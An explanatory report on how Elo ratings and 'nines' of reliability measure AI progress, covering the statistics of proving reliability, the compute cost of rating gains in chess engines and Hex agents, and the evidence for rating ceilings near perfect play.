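# Chess Ratings and Nines of Reliability: What Each Further Gain in AI Performance Costs, and Where Gains May Stop

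## How ratings and nines of reliability measure progress

Researchers commonly report progress in artificial intelligence on two kinds of scale. In games such as chess and Go, they use ratings, which measure playing strength so that a given gap between two players always predicts the same average result. For work that a system either completes or fails, such as a car journey without a crash or a program that passes its tests, engineers count "nines", where 90% success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Equal steps on either scale may take unequal effort, even when progress looks steady on a chart, and some activities have a limit on how well anyone can do them. How far scores can rise, and how much effort that takes, depends partly on the systems and partly on how the two scales work.

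### Elo ratings

Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, designed the standard rating for the US Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. The quantity it predicts is the expected score: the average result of a game, counting a win as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. When one player's rating is $d$ points above another's, the higher-rated player's expected score is

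$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 10/11, or about 0.91.

The formula rests on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which gives each player a positive number $\gamma$ for strength. A player's expected score is their share of the two players' combined strength, $\gamma_i/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)$, so someone with ten times the strength is expected to score ten points for every one the opponent scores. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) gives the rating as $400 \log_{10}\gamma$. A gain of 400 points therefore means ten times the strength and ten times the odds of success against any fixed opponent, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

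The number 400 is a convention. According to the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of lecture notes, the US federation already grouped players into classes 200 points wide, and Elo wanted a player one class above an opponent to score roughly 75%. The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), calls its scale "an arbitrary one" in its rating regulations.

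Ratings are also relative. Adding 500 points to the rating of every player in a pool would change no predictions, because the formula uses only the differences between ratings. A rating from one pool therefore means little in another unless the two pools share opponents. In March 2024, FIDE raised ratings between 1000 and 2000 into the range from 1400 to 2000 to correct predictions that had drifted. A player rated 1500 went to 1700 without playing any better.

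A more demanding assumption is that strength adds up. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, point out that A's lead over B plus B's lead over C must equal A's lead over C, where a lead is the logarithm of the odds of winning. Strength must therefore be transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Rock-paper-scissors violates this completely, and the strategy game StarCraft II violates it in part. Ratings can be misleading even in a game without such cycles. Suppose A scores 55% against both B and C, while B scores 95% against C. A is favored against both opponents, but A averages 1.10 points from one game against each of the others and B averages 1.40. When all three play each other equally often, the fitted ratings follow these totals, so B is rated highest. A player can therefore gain rating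 points by beating weak opponents more often, without improving against the strongest one.

The rating scale itself has no maximum. A player would need an infinite rating lead to have an expected score of exactly 1, and FIDE describes the rating difference for a 100% score as "necessarily indeterminate", printing 800 as a notional value. Any ceiling has to come from the game. In many games, perfect play, which never worsens the outcome a position allows, has a finite rating. For small boards of Hex, researchers can use that rating as the zero of the scale.

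### Converting nines into rating points

A nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate. Going from 90% to 99% success adds one nine, and so does going from 99% to 99.9%, although the second gain is ten times smaller in percentage points. In Elo's formula, a player with an expected score of $E$ has a rating lead of $d = 400\log_{10}\left(E/(1-E)\right)$, where $E/(1-E)$ is the odds of success. Near 100%, the odds are approximately one divided by the failure rate, so each further nine adds about 400 points to the lead.

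| Expected score against a fixed opponent | Odds | Lead by the formula | Points added by the last nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 382 | 382 (from 50%) |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 798 | 417 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 1,200 | 402 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | 1,600 | 400 |

One nine is therefore worth about 400 rating points, and either will count as one increment in what follows.

The equivalence follows from the formula, but whether it holds for players is less certain. FIDE still converts scores with a table that Elo built on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. The table and the formula almost agree for a 75% score, at 193 and 191 points. But the table gives 366 points for 90% and 677 for 99%, so the second nine is worth 311 points instead of the formula's 417, and on a normal curve each later nine would be worth even less. Ordinary games between near-equals provide little evidence about which curve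 is right, because the curves differ noticeably only at the high scores where nines matter. Later tests found that weak players win more often than the normal curve predicts, which gives the formula some support, but its predictions for a lead of 1,200 points are still mostly extrapolation.

Draws further complicate the comparison, because a 90% score in ten games can mean nine wins and a loss or eight wins and two draws. For this reason, the University at Buffalo notes use the term "points expectation" in preference to "win probability". In their example, an international master (the title below grandmaster) playing ten games against Magnus Carlsen, for many years the top-rated player, would be expected to draw one and lose the rest. Carlsen would then score 95% without losing a game. Anyone who treats the missing 5% as a failure rate has to define failure, since the 5% comes entirely from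 a draw.

### How failures compound

A long task usually succeeds only if every step does. Let $p$ be the step accuracy, the chance that a system carries out one step correctly. If steps fail independently, $n$ steps all succeed with probability $p^n$. With two nines of step accuracy ($p = 0.99$), a 100-step task succeeds 36.6% of the time. A third nine ($p = 0.999$) raises that to 90.5%. With three nines, a 1,000-step task succeeds about as often as a 100-step task does with two.

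Butler and Finelli worked through this arithmetic for flight-control programs at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example program handles ten inputs a second for ten hours, or 360,000 inputs in all, and its probability of failing during the flight must be no more than one in a billion, which is nine nines of reliability. To meet that requirement, the probability of failure on each input must be below about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is more than fourteen nines.

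The formula $p^n$ assumes that steps fail independently. If a system gets every step wrong on one day in a hundred and none wrong on the other days, its average step accuracy is 99%, yet it finishes a hundred-step task on 99% of days, far above the 36.6% that $p^n$ predicts. Clustered failures do harm, however, when engineers try to improve reliability by running several versions of a program and taking the majority answer. This makes a small failure rate much smaller only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish such independence for separately written programs at the failure rates that aircraft need, and that the arguments for assuming it are too weak.

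### What it takes to prove a nine

Showing that a system is reliable is separate from making it reliable, and the number of trials needed to show it follows from statistics alone. Suppose a system completes $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were $q$, the probability of this would be $(1-q)^n$. The largest failure rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the value of $q$ for which this probability is 5%. Taking logarithms of $(1-q)^n = 0.05$ gives $n\ln(1-q) \approx -3$, and since $\ln(1-q)$ is close to $-q$ for small $q$, the bound is $q \approx 3/n$.

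If a system completes $n$ trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who were claiming zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations, provided $n$ exceeded 30. Three hundred trials without a failure support a claim of 99% reliability, 3,000 support 99.9%, and 30,000 support 99.99%. Each further nine takes ten times as many trials to demonstrate, however long it took engineers to achieve, and any failure raises the number required.

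Current tests of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) are small by this standard. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) uses ten public agent benchmarks with between 45 and 607 tasks each. A perfect score on the smallest would show only that the failure rate is below about 7%, and on the largest, below about 0.5%. One pass through any of them could not establish a third nine, even if the tasks were a fair sample of the work people care about.

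Telling two systems apart also takes many runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measures how much an agent's benchmark score varies from run to run, and reports a median standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. With that much variation, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes four times as many, or 36. The gains from successive nines shrink much faster than that. Going from 90% to 99% reliability adds 9 points, going from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.9, and going from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 0.09. The variation between runs should also shrink as failures become rare, and if it behaves like the noise in repeated coin tosses, each nine again takes about ten times as much testing.

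Testing becomes impractical when the required reliability is extremely high. For a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight, Butler and Finelli calculate that a single copy of the system would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. Ten thousand copies running at once would still need 114 years. Some systems can be tested faster than they run in normal use. A program that receives one input a day, and whose response a tester can check in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.32 years. But a flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, which leaves little room to speed up testing, and checking whether each answer is right can take longer than producing it. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability levels anyone can scientifically justify claiming for software are "relatively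 modest".

### What an increment costs, and where gains stop

The effort needed for each further gain has to be measured, and it can follow three patterns. In the first, each nine, or each 400 rating points, takes as much effort as the last. Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI work on Tesla's driver-assistance system, has claimed that every nine takes the same amount of work. In the second, the effort multiplies with each gain, so progress continues only while resources grow exponentially. In the third, the effort grows without limit as performance nears a ceiling, until no amount of resources can produce the next gain.

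Neumann and Gros found the two harsher patterns in a single experiment. They used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself, to train agents of many sizes on two board games, Connect Four and Pentago. They then rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents by having them play each other. Among the best agents at each level of training compute, playing strength grew as compute to the power 0.55. Each doubling of compute therefore added about 66 rating points, and a gain of 400 points took about six doublings, or some 66 times the compute. The next 400 points took another factor of 66, for a total of over 4,000 times the starting compute. On a chart that counts compute in doublings, ratings rise in a straight line, so progress can look steady even though each equal gain multiplies the compute required. The line then flattened as the agents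 reached perfect play or came close to it.

The pattern also depends on whether effort is measured in repairs or in testing time. Butler and Finelli took failure data from an earlier experiment in which programmers removed bugs from six programs one at a time. For one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these probabilities implies that each repair cut the rate about fourfold, so each nine took 1.6 repairs at every level (across the six programs, the figure ranges from 0.6 to 4.2). But a tester finds the next bug only by running into it, and a bug ten times rarer takes ten times as long to find, so each further nine takes about ten times as much testing time as the one before. If the line held all the way to aircraft-grade reliability, the last bug alone would take about 340,000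 years to find. It is doubtful that even the number of repairs per nine would stay constant, because most of that program's improvement came by the third repair, and the last three on their own imply between five and six repairs per nine.

Gains may stop because of a limit in the task or in the test. A task ceiling is a limit set by the task itself. Perfect play is the clearest example, because no better player can exist. A measurement ceiling is the point above which a test gives better systems the same score. Chess ratings have one because FIDE's table counts any lead above 735 points as an expected score of 100%. A top player's rating changes after each game by ten times the difference between the actual and expected scores. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* gives the example of a grandmaster rated 2650 facing a player rated 1900. The grandmaster loses ten points for a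 loss and five for a draw but gains nothing for a win, so games like this cannot show how much stronger the grandmaster becomes.

Benchmarks reach the same condition when they have too few trials or wrong answer keys. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats an agent benchmark as three layers, from generating tasks to scoring results, and faults in these layers compound much as failed steps do. If each layer were 97% sound, the whole test would be at most about 91% sound. More repetitions do not help with these faults. Several well-known benchmarks score each result with one fixed rule, such as a set of software tests, and a mistaken rule produces the same wrong score every time.

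A flat curve looks the same in either case, so telling the ceilings apart requires an independent standard. For Connect Four, Neumann and Gros had a program that plays perfectly. Their largest agents came within ten rating points of it, which shows that they levelled off because they were close to perfect play. For Pentago, the standard was their own best agent, given ten times the search per move and a four-terabyte database of perfect moves for the early part of the game. Agents levelled off near that player's strength, but it was only close to perfect, so its own limits may explain some of the flattening.

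## Chess engines: rating gains, computing power and draws

Computer chess has more than forty years of ratings, but nobody has a program that plays the whole game perfectly, so chess lacks the standard of perfect play that Neumann and Gros had for Connect Four. Testers rate chess engines (programs that search ahead through possible moves and score the positions they reach) mostly by playing them against one another. These ratings show how much stronger engines have become. It is harder to tell how far they still are from perfect play, and most of the evidence comes from how much extra thinking time still helps and how often games end in draws.

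### The rating record

The Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list goes back to 1984 and draws on thousands of games at tournament speed. Its first leader was the Novag Super Constellation, a chess computer with a 4-megahertz processor and a rating of 1631. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the top rating on the list to 2018 and looks for sudden jumps, measured in years of ordinary progress. The rise is close to a straight line, with no jump of ten years or more. The one notable jump, in 2008, was equal to about four years of progress. Part of it came from new equipment, because the testers moved some programs from a 1.2-gigahertz machine to a 2.4-gigahertz one at about the time a much stronger program, Rybka 3, took the lead.

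*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) gives a rating of 3544 for a leading engine of 2021, apparently from the same list. That would make the average gain since 1984 about 52 points a year, or 400 points in a little under eight years. The computing power used for each 400-point increment was not constant, though. By 2020 the Swedish testers were running the top engine on a 3.6-gigahertz processor, which had 900 times the clock speed of the 1984 machine and also did far more work in each cycle.

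That engine was Stockfish, a free program that volunteers write and test on donated computer time, and it has dominated engine championships for years. The Stockfish team reported that version 17, released in September 2024, gained up to 46 points over version 16. The team then reported gains over the previous version of up to 46 points for version 18, in January 2026, and up to 44 for version 19, later in 2026.

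A 46-point lead corresponds to an expected score of only 56.6%. The announcements also report results for game pairs, in which two engines play the same opening twice, swapping colors. These results are far more one-sided. Version 17 won up to 4.5 times as many pairs as it lost, version 18 four times as many, and version 19 more than three times as many.

Draws explain the difference. The Stockfish project's user guide gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner is plainly the stronger engine, but its 58.5% score converts to a lead of just 60 points. To get fewer draws, testers start games from openings that give one side a clear advantage, which also changes the rating gap. Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 164 points from unbalanced openings and by 72 points from more balanced ones, with one minute a game plus 0.6 seconds a move in both sets of test matches.

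Small gains also take many games to confirm when most games are draws. If 84% of games are draws, a tester needs about 75,000 games to measure the rating difference between two engines to within one point at 95% confidence. This is consistent with the project's own advice that accurate figures typically take tens of thousands of games.

When one side is much stronger, the problem is reversed. Hippke set Stockfish against Rebel 6, from one of the strongest engine series of the 1980s and 1990s, and Stockfish won all 1,000 games. By the rule of three, Rebel's chance of a draw was probably below 0.3%, which puts the rating gap at more than about 1,130 points, but the match cannot show how much more. Stockfish has no meaningful rating on the human scale for the same reason. To establish one, a person would have to play it until they had at least a handful of draws and wins.

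### What each doubling of thinking time buys

Ken Thompson ran some of the earliest tests in the late 1970s with his chess machine Belle. He played copies of Belle against each other, with one copy searching one ply (a move by one side) deeper than the other. The three-ply copy scored 4 out of 20 against the four-ply copy, which converts to a gap of 241 rating points. The four-ply copy scored 5.5 out of 20 against the five-ply copy, a gap of 168 points. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives an overall gain of about 200 points per ply, and adds that a later experiment by Thompson and Joe Condon found diminishing returns beyond depth seven. Each extra ply took roughly 5.5 times the computing power, so 200 points per ply is about 80 points per doubling of computing power. Each match had only 20 games, so these gaps had standard errors of 80 points or more, and it would have been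 hard to see exactly where the gains began to shrink.

Some forecasts based on such tests were too low and others too high. Regan recalls that in 1990 Hans Berliner and his colleagues, after extensive self-play experiments, concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world-championship player in the foreseeable future. The team behind a rival machine, Deep Thought, projected a rating of 3400 for a search of 14 or 15 plies. Deep Thought's successor, Deep Blue, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, playing at a level that Regan places between the two projections.

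*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) gives the clearest picture of a single engine over a wide range of thinking times. Hippke played Stockfish 8, a version from 2016, against itself with half the thinking time, then halved the time again, twelve times in all. Adding up the results in groups of four shows how quickly the gains from extra time shrink.

| Positions searched per move | Points gained over four doublings | Average per doubling |
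|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,000 | 899 | 225 |
| 68,000 to 1.1 million | 403 | 101 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 97 | 24 |

One doubling added 335 points at the smallest computing budget but only 14 at the largest, where one copy had 90 seconds for 40 moves and the other had 45. Hippke based the 14-point figure on only 100 games, so the true gain could be anywhere from zero to about 45 points. The gains from individual doublings at smaller budgets also vary erratically (108 points, then 67, then 53, then 175), but the overall decline is much too large to be noise.

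The decline starts earlier in some engines than in others. Houdini 3, a rival from 2013, gained 303 points from a doubling at 2,000 positions a move, and the gain fell smoothly to 79 points at 2 million. Stockfish 8's gain dropped below 70 points a doubling at around 1 million positions a move, while Houdini's did so only at around 4 million.

A series of matches in October 2021 tested newer engines with between one and sixteen seconds a move. Stockfish 14 gained 37, 35, 15 and 27 points from the four successive doublings, or 114 in all, though the rise at the end may well be noise. Komodo Dragon 2.5, its closest competitor, gained 55, 47, 44 and 34. Fruit 2.1, an engine rated about 1,000 points lower, still gained 112 points when its time went from eight seconds to sixteen. At that last doubling, 89% of the games between the two copies of Stockfish ended in draws, against 44% for Fruit.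 Extra time therefore helps less once an engine's mistakes are too rare, or too small, for a copy with twice the time to turn into wins.

If a doubling adds $g$ points, a gain of 400 points takes $400/g$ doublings, which multiplies the computing power by $2^{400/g}$.

| Points per doubling | Where the figure comes from | Computing power for 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Houdini 3 at 2,000 positions a move | 2.5 times |
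| 100 | Rule of thumb from Thompson's time | 16 times |
| 70 | Rule of thumb for modern engines | about 50 times |
| 30 | Stockfish 14, one to sixteen seconds a move | about 10,000 times |

Hippke admits that the figure of 70 began as a rule of thumb on forums, but it has some support. An older version of Stockfish gained 218 points when given eight times the thinking time, or 73 per doubling. The figure is also close to the 66 points that Neumann and Gros found for Connect Four, although they were doubling the computing power used for training. The last row is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that Stockfish would keep gaining 30 points per doubling for thirteen more doublings, when its gains were already shrinking over the four doublings that testers measured.

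### Hardware and better programs

Much of the improvement in engines' ratings came from better algorithms rather than longer searches. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) estimated that better algorithms had reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about 100, equivalent to ten years of progress. He first calculated that a modern Stockfish running on a 1994 home computer could have matched Kasparov. A year later, a more careful measurement led him to move the date to 1997, the year IBM needed a supercomputer to match Kasparov. In practice, PC engines reached that level only around 2006.

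To split the progress between hardware and software, Hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over those years, a good desktop processor became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. With eight times as much time, the old version gained 189 points, and it needed 32 times as much to match the new one. The gap between the versions was 379 points on a list that includes many engines and 631 points in the Stockfish project's own tests, where versions of Stockfish play each other. Dividing 189 by these two figures, Hippke concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50% of the progress and algorithms 50 to 70%.

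The calculation probably overstates hardware's share. Both gaps compare the two versions on equal hardware, so they measure only better software, and the 189 points from faster processors should be added to each gap. That puts hardware's share at between 23 and 33%. Counting in doublings avoids the disagreement over points. Hardware contributed three doublings (a factor of eight) and software five (a factor of 32), so hardware's share was three-eighths, or about 38%. All of these figures come from games of 30 seconds or less.

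Software has kept improving since. The Stockfish team says that version 17 analyzes games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality. In test matches with ten-second games, version 14 needed about six times as long to match version 17. In one-minute games it still lost with eight times as long, and would have needed an estimated 16 times as long to draw level. Three years of software work were therefore equivalent to about two and a half doublings of thinking time in the faster games and about four in the slower ones. The same improvement tends to add fewer rating points in slower games, because each doubling adds fewer points there.

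Some of this software progress also depends on computing power. Stockfish has used a small neural network to judge positions since version 12, in 2020. The team trained the networks for version 18 on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by another engine, Leela Chess Zero, and used hundreds of billions for version 19. Volunteers' computers also play the test games used to decide which changes to keep. A count of positions searched per move leaves out all this computing, so the share of progress that Hippke's method assigns to algorithms includes gains from computing done in advance, at least for the versions with neural networks.

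### Draws and the limit of perfect play

Every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss for the side to move if both players make no mistakes. Regan describes a near-universal belief that the starting position is a draw. Researchers have proved this for checkers, but not for chess. The complete tables of perfect chess play cover only positions with seven or fewer pieces, and they already fill 140 terabytes. If the belief is right, a player who never turns a drawn position into a lost one cannot be beaten from the normal start, however strong the opponent. This would be a task ceiling, as defined in the previous section.

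Regan turns the idea into a limit on ratings. Suppose that an engine rated $R$ can hold a draw in a share $d$ of its games against any opponent at all, and loses the rest. Its expected score is then $d/2$, and by the rating formula the opponent's lead can be no more than

$$x = 400\log_{10}\frac{2-d}{d}$$

If the engine could draw 10% of its games against a perfect player, no opponent could score well enough against it to be rated more than 512 points higher. The limit would be 191 points if it could draw half of them, and 35 if it could draw 90%. Regan does not estimate $d$, and nobody can measure it without a perfect opponent. He adds that the engine might have to vary its moves at random, since an opponent who found one winning line against a predictable engine could keep repeating it.

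No perfect opponent is available, so the evidence comes from games between strong but imperfect players. According to the Stockfish project, the draw rate between top engines of similar strength approaches 100% from balanced openings, especially in slower games and on powerful hardware. Losses are rare even against other engines. In a 2020 post in the thread *Doubling of time control*, a member of the computer-chess forum TalkChess counted 13 losses for Stockfish 12 in 1,390 fast games and 2 in 566 slower ones, although its opponents in the slower games were weaker.

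Correspondence chess is a more extreme test, because players have months for each game and use engines throughout. The International Correspondence Chess Federation's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) gives the result of its 33rd world championship final, which ran from November 2022 to August 2025. Of the 136 games, 126 were draws. The other ten were wins by default after one player, the former world champion A. S. Dronov, died suddenly. Ten players shared the title because each had one of these wins and drew every other game. The 34th final began in December 2024 with 15 players. The following year's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) states that 54% of the final's games had finished, "unfortunately all in draws".

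Together, the two finals had about 183 games and no wins on the board. By the rule of three, the true share of decisive games at this level is probably below 1.6%. The unfinished games could change this estimate slightly, because players can agree to a draw early while a win usually takes longer. A larger doubt is that the players rely on similar engines. If two engines misjudge a position in the same way, neither will exploit the other's mistake, and they can draw a game that a perfect player would have won. No number of draws between similar players can rule out these correlated errors.

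Endgame tables make it possible to compare engines with perfect play, but only in the last part of the game. No such tables exist for the opening and middlegame, where most decisions are made. Testers gave several versions of Stockfish access to tables covering all positions with six or fewer pieces. The tables added 14 to 17 rating points to versions 6 to 11 but only 2.7 to version 15. This suggests that version 15 was already playing nearly all of those endings correctly, even in games of about ten seconds.

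The rating gaps between versions also shrink in slower games. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates each Stockfish release on games that start from a balanced set of openings, with a base time of 8, 60 or 144 seconds a game plus a small increment per move.

| Stockfish versions | Points gained at 8 seconds | At 60 seconds | At 144 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 12 (Nov 2016 to Sept 2020) | 294 | 209 | 221 |
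| 12 to 15 (Sept 2020 to Apr 2022) | 135 | 117 | 69 |
| 15 to 18 (Apr 2022 to Jan 2026) | 92 | 22 | 66 |
| Total | 521 | 348 | 356 |

In just over nine years, Stockfish gained 521 points in the fastest games and about 350 in the slower ones. The gains became smaller over time. The first and last periods in the table are almost equally long, but the last brought less than a third as many points at 8 and 144 seconds, and about a tenth as many at 60 seconds. The 60-second figure may be partly chance, because version 15 is rated nine points above its successor, 15.1, at that speed. The gains are also no smaller at 144 seconds than at 60, as they would be if engines were rapidly approaching perfect play. The table is evidence that progress in ordinary chess has slowed, but it doesn't show that progress has stopped.

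### Estimates of the highest possible rating

Several people have tried to estimate the rating ceiling. Regan writes only that it "may be near at hand" for chess, and higher for Go. His argument shows why a ceiling should exist, but it can't be calculated without a value for $d$.

Kai Laskos, another member of TalkChess, had by 2017 estimated a ceiling of 3700 to 3800 on the scale of CCRL, a widely used engine rating list. He reasoned that at this level the engine Komodo would gain nothing from a further doubling of time and would draw every game against itself. In 2020 he withdrew the general claim, writing that ratings, gains per doubling and draw rates all depend on the openings, the pool of opponents and how the rating model treats draws. By then, Stockfish 12 was rated about 3700 on CCRL's list of fast games, and Stockfish 14 reached 3745 the next year.

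Laskos also pointed out that a perfect player need not have the highest rating. A player that looked up safe moves in a complete table would never lose a drawn position, but it might not choose moves that made the game difficult for its opponent. As Black, it might never beat Stockfish 12 from the normal start, while a later, imperfect version of Stockfish that set traps might occasionally win and earn a higher rating. If an engine could beat every imperfect opponent every time, its rating would have no upper limit. Regan's bound excludes that case only if some engine in the pool can reliably draw or win a share of its games against such an engine.

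In the same forum thread, a member fitted a curve to the gains from eight successive doublings of time, leaving out the error bars. The gains fell steadily from 144 points to 51, and the curve levels off at 863 points above the starting strength, 97 above the last measurement. That limit depends on a choice he made in the fitting. He first let the stronger side's score approach 100%, which allows the rating to grow without limit, but the curve fitted poorly. He then capped the score at 99.31%, the average of eight values calculated from the data, which produced the 863-point limit. A cap of 99.9% would raise the limit to 1,200 points, because at such high scores a small change in the cap has a large effect.

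Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of the chess company ChessBase, argues for a higher figure. In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Friedel (2026) writes that chess is essentially a draw, and that a computer that calculates deeply enough can steer any game into at least a draw. This is the standard argument for a ceiling, though no player can save a position that is already lost. He estimates that computers reach this point at around 4000, but gives no calculation. A reader who commented on the article had, in about 2010, extrapolated from rising draw rates and put a perfect player near 3800, or perhaps 3700. The reader did not show the working either, and draw rates depend heavily on the openings.

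These numbers are not on the same scale. According to the Stockfish project, version 15.1 was rated above 4000 on some lists in 2022, while the stronger version 18 is rated no more than 3665 on the Computer Chess Index. Neither rating shows whether Friedel's limit has been broken, because a list's zero point is arbitrary. A useful estimate would have to specify an engine, a set of openings and a thinking time, and include how many more points a perfect player could gain under those conditions.

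### What unbalanced openings show

Results from unbalanced openings are the main reason to doubt that engines have reached their limit. Progress has hardly slowed in the Stockfish team's own tests, with gains of 46, 46 and 44 points over the last three releases, and version 19 still won more than three game pairs for each one it lost. Version 17 won 30,376 of 35,840 pairs against version 14 from unbalanced openings and lost 195. It won 13,475 pairs from more balanced openings, lost 131 and tied 62%.

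If an opening is a true win for White, two perfect players will each win once with White. If it is a true draw, they will draw both games. Either way the pair is tied, so an engine that loses a pair must have made at least one move that changed the proper result. Version 14 lost about 85% of its pairs against version 17. Under these conditions, at least, engines as recent as version 18 were well short of perfect play.

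The same result does not show that engines would make mistakes from the normal starting position. Testers pick unbalanced openings because they lie close to the line between a win and a draw, where one inaccurate move can change the result. The normal start seems to lie far from that line, so a player can make several small mistakes and still draw. Engines may therefore be near the ceiling for chess as people usually play it but far from the ceiling for all the positions the rules allow. The 44 points for version 19 also cannot be added to a rating from balanced openings, because the size of a gap depends on the openings used. The gap between versions 14 and 17 was more than twice as large on one set of openings as on the other, and testers could keep such gaps wide by choosing positions still closer to the line.

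Unbalanced openings have their own ceiling, because two perfect players would tie every pair of games. Version 14 needed 16 times as much time to match version 17, and this ratio is a better guide to progress than either rating gap because it hardly depends on the openings. It still does not show how far the engines are from perfect play, because that would require knowing how a perfect player scores from the same positions.

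Correspondence players face the same problem as the engine testers. Posters in Uski's forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* describe a trial tournament that used unbalanced openings, as the engine championships do. ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* reports another experiment, a scoring system that separates players by the kind of draws they make.

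## Hex: the price of rating points up to perfect play

In the board game Hex, unlike in chess, researchers can measure how far a player is from perfect play. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides. One of them always succeeds, so there are no draws. The usual board has 11 cells along each side, but the rules work at any size, so researchers can make the game harder in small steps without changing anything else. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to nine by nine. If its rating is set to zero, every other player's rating shows how far that player is below perfect play.

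Hex ratings have a ceiling even though the game has no draws. With correct play, whoever moves first can always win, so two perfect players who alternate the first move each win half their games. A player rated 400 points below perfect play has an expected score of 1/11 against a perfect opponent, so it wins about 18% of the games in which it moves first and none of the others. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) suggests that in a game without draws, strength could grow without limit against a fixed opponent. In Hex, that requires an opponent that makes a losing mistake in every game it starts. Otherwise ratings have a limit, as they do in chess when an engine can always draw some games.

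### What rating points cost in training

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much training compute each gain in rating takes. Jones trained agents with AlphaZero, the self-play algorithm that Neumann and Gros later used for Connect Four. In AlphaZero, a neural network estimates who will win from a given position and suggests promising moves. A tree search uses both to look ahead and choose a move. The agent plays against itself, and training adjusts the network to better predict the results of these games and the moves the search preferred. The improved network then makes the next searches stronger.

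Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from three by three to nine by nine, and saved about 2,800 snapshots during training. Every pair of snapshots for the same board size played 1,024 matches. Even that many matches cannot directly measure a very large gap in strength, so Jones compared the strongest and weakest snapshots through those of intermediate strength.

On a chart of rating against the logarithm of compute, each training run follows an S-curve: the agent starts out playing almost at random, improves quickly, and then levels off. Small networks start improving early but level off at a low rating, while larger ones need more compute before they improve but end up stronger. The best snapshots at each compute budget, taken across all the runs, form a straight line called the compute frontier. Someone who watched a single run level off might conclude that progress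 was ending, even though a larger network could have used the same extra compute to keep improving at the earlier rate.

The frontier has three parts. It is flat at the level of random play until there is enough compute to learn anything. It then rises by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in compute (510 in the fitted equation), and goes flat again at perfect play. On the rising part, a gain of 400 points, or one nine against a fixed opponent, multiplies the compute by

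$$10^{400/510} \approx 6$$

Gaining the next 400 points multiplies the compute by six again, to about 37 times the starting amount. Doubling the compute adds about 150 points, more than twice as many as in Connect Four. But an agent that already plays perfectly cannot gain another 400 points with any amount of compute.

The compute needed for perfect play grows about sevenfold with each row and column added to the board, so a nine-by-nine board takes roughly 118,000 times as much as a three-by-three board. If the pattern held for two more sizes, the usual 11-by-11 board would take 49 times as much as nine by nine. An agent with just enough compute for perfect play on a seven-by-seven board would be about 430 rating points short of perfect play on eight by eight and about 860 short on nine by nine.

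The factor of seven combines two changes. Each larger board roughly doubles the compute agents need before they improve on random play at all, and it adds about 270 points to the climb from there, which multiplies the compute by another 3.4. The slope of that climb is the same on every board. The doubling and the 270 points follow from Jones's fitted coefficients. The paper's text instead gives fourfold and 500 points, which do not match the coefficients.

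### Training against search

An agent can also use compute while it plays, by searching more positions before each move. Jones found that an agent with ten times as much training needs about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well, down to a minimum of a single position.

Whether more training or more search is cheaper depends on how much the agent will play, because a developer pays for training once and for search at every move. Suppose training costs $T$ and all the searching the agent will ever do costs $S$. Training ten times as much costs an extra $9T$ and saves $14/15$ of $S$, so it is worthwhile once $S$ is more than about 9.6 times $T$. Extra training therefore makes sense for an agent that will play millions of games, but not for one that will play only a few exhibition matches, which should search more instead. Additional search also eventually stops helping. Fogelson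 and colleagues cite Jones's ratings as an example of performance that levels off as search compute grows, although the rating formula doesn't require it to.

### How the slope varies between games

Jones noticed that an agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time, and compared this to a lottery in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. If one player draws $n$ numbers and the other draws $m$, each of the $n+m$ numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability $n/(n+m)$, which is two-thirds when $n = 2m$.

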